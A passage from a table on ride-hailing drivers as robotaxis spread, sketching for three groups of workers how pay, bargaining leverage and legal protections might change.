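| People whom software directs | Depends on how the software sets prices and how many drivers compete for each ride, with or without robotaxis | About as hard to organize as before, because drivers still work alone and newcomers can still replace them | Rights to an explanation and an appeal remain useful, and workers in warehouses and offices start to demand them |
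| People whom nobody needs | Hardly changes, because it is already close to the least that drivers will accept | Hardly change, because they already cost platforms very little | Lawmakers already have little reason to listen, so drivers win few protections anywhere |
| People at an early stage of losing their necessity | May rise while platforms are short of drivers, then falls and no longer recovers when drivers quit | Stop fewer rides, first in quiet hours and eventually at rush hour | Drivers win most while there are many of them, and later campaigns seek compensation for lost work more than better conditions |
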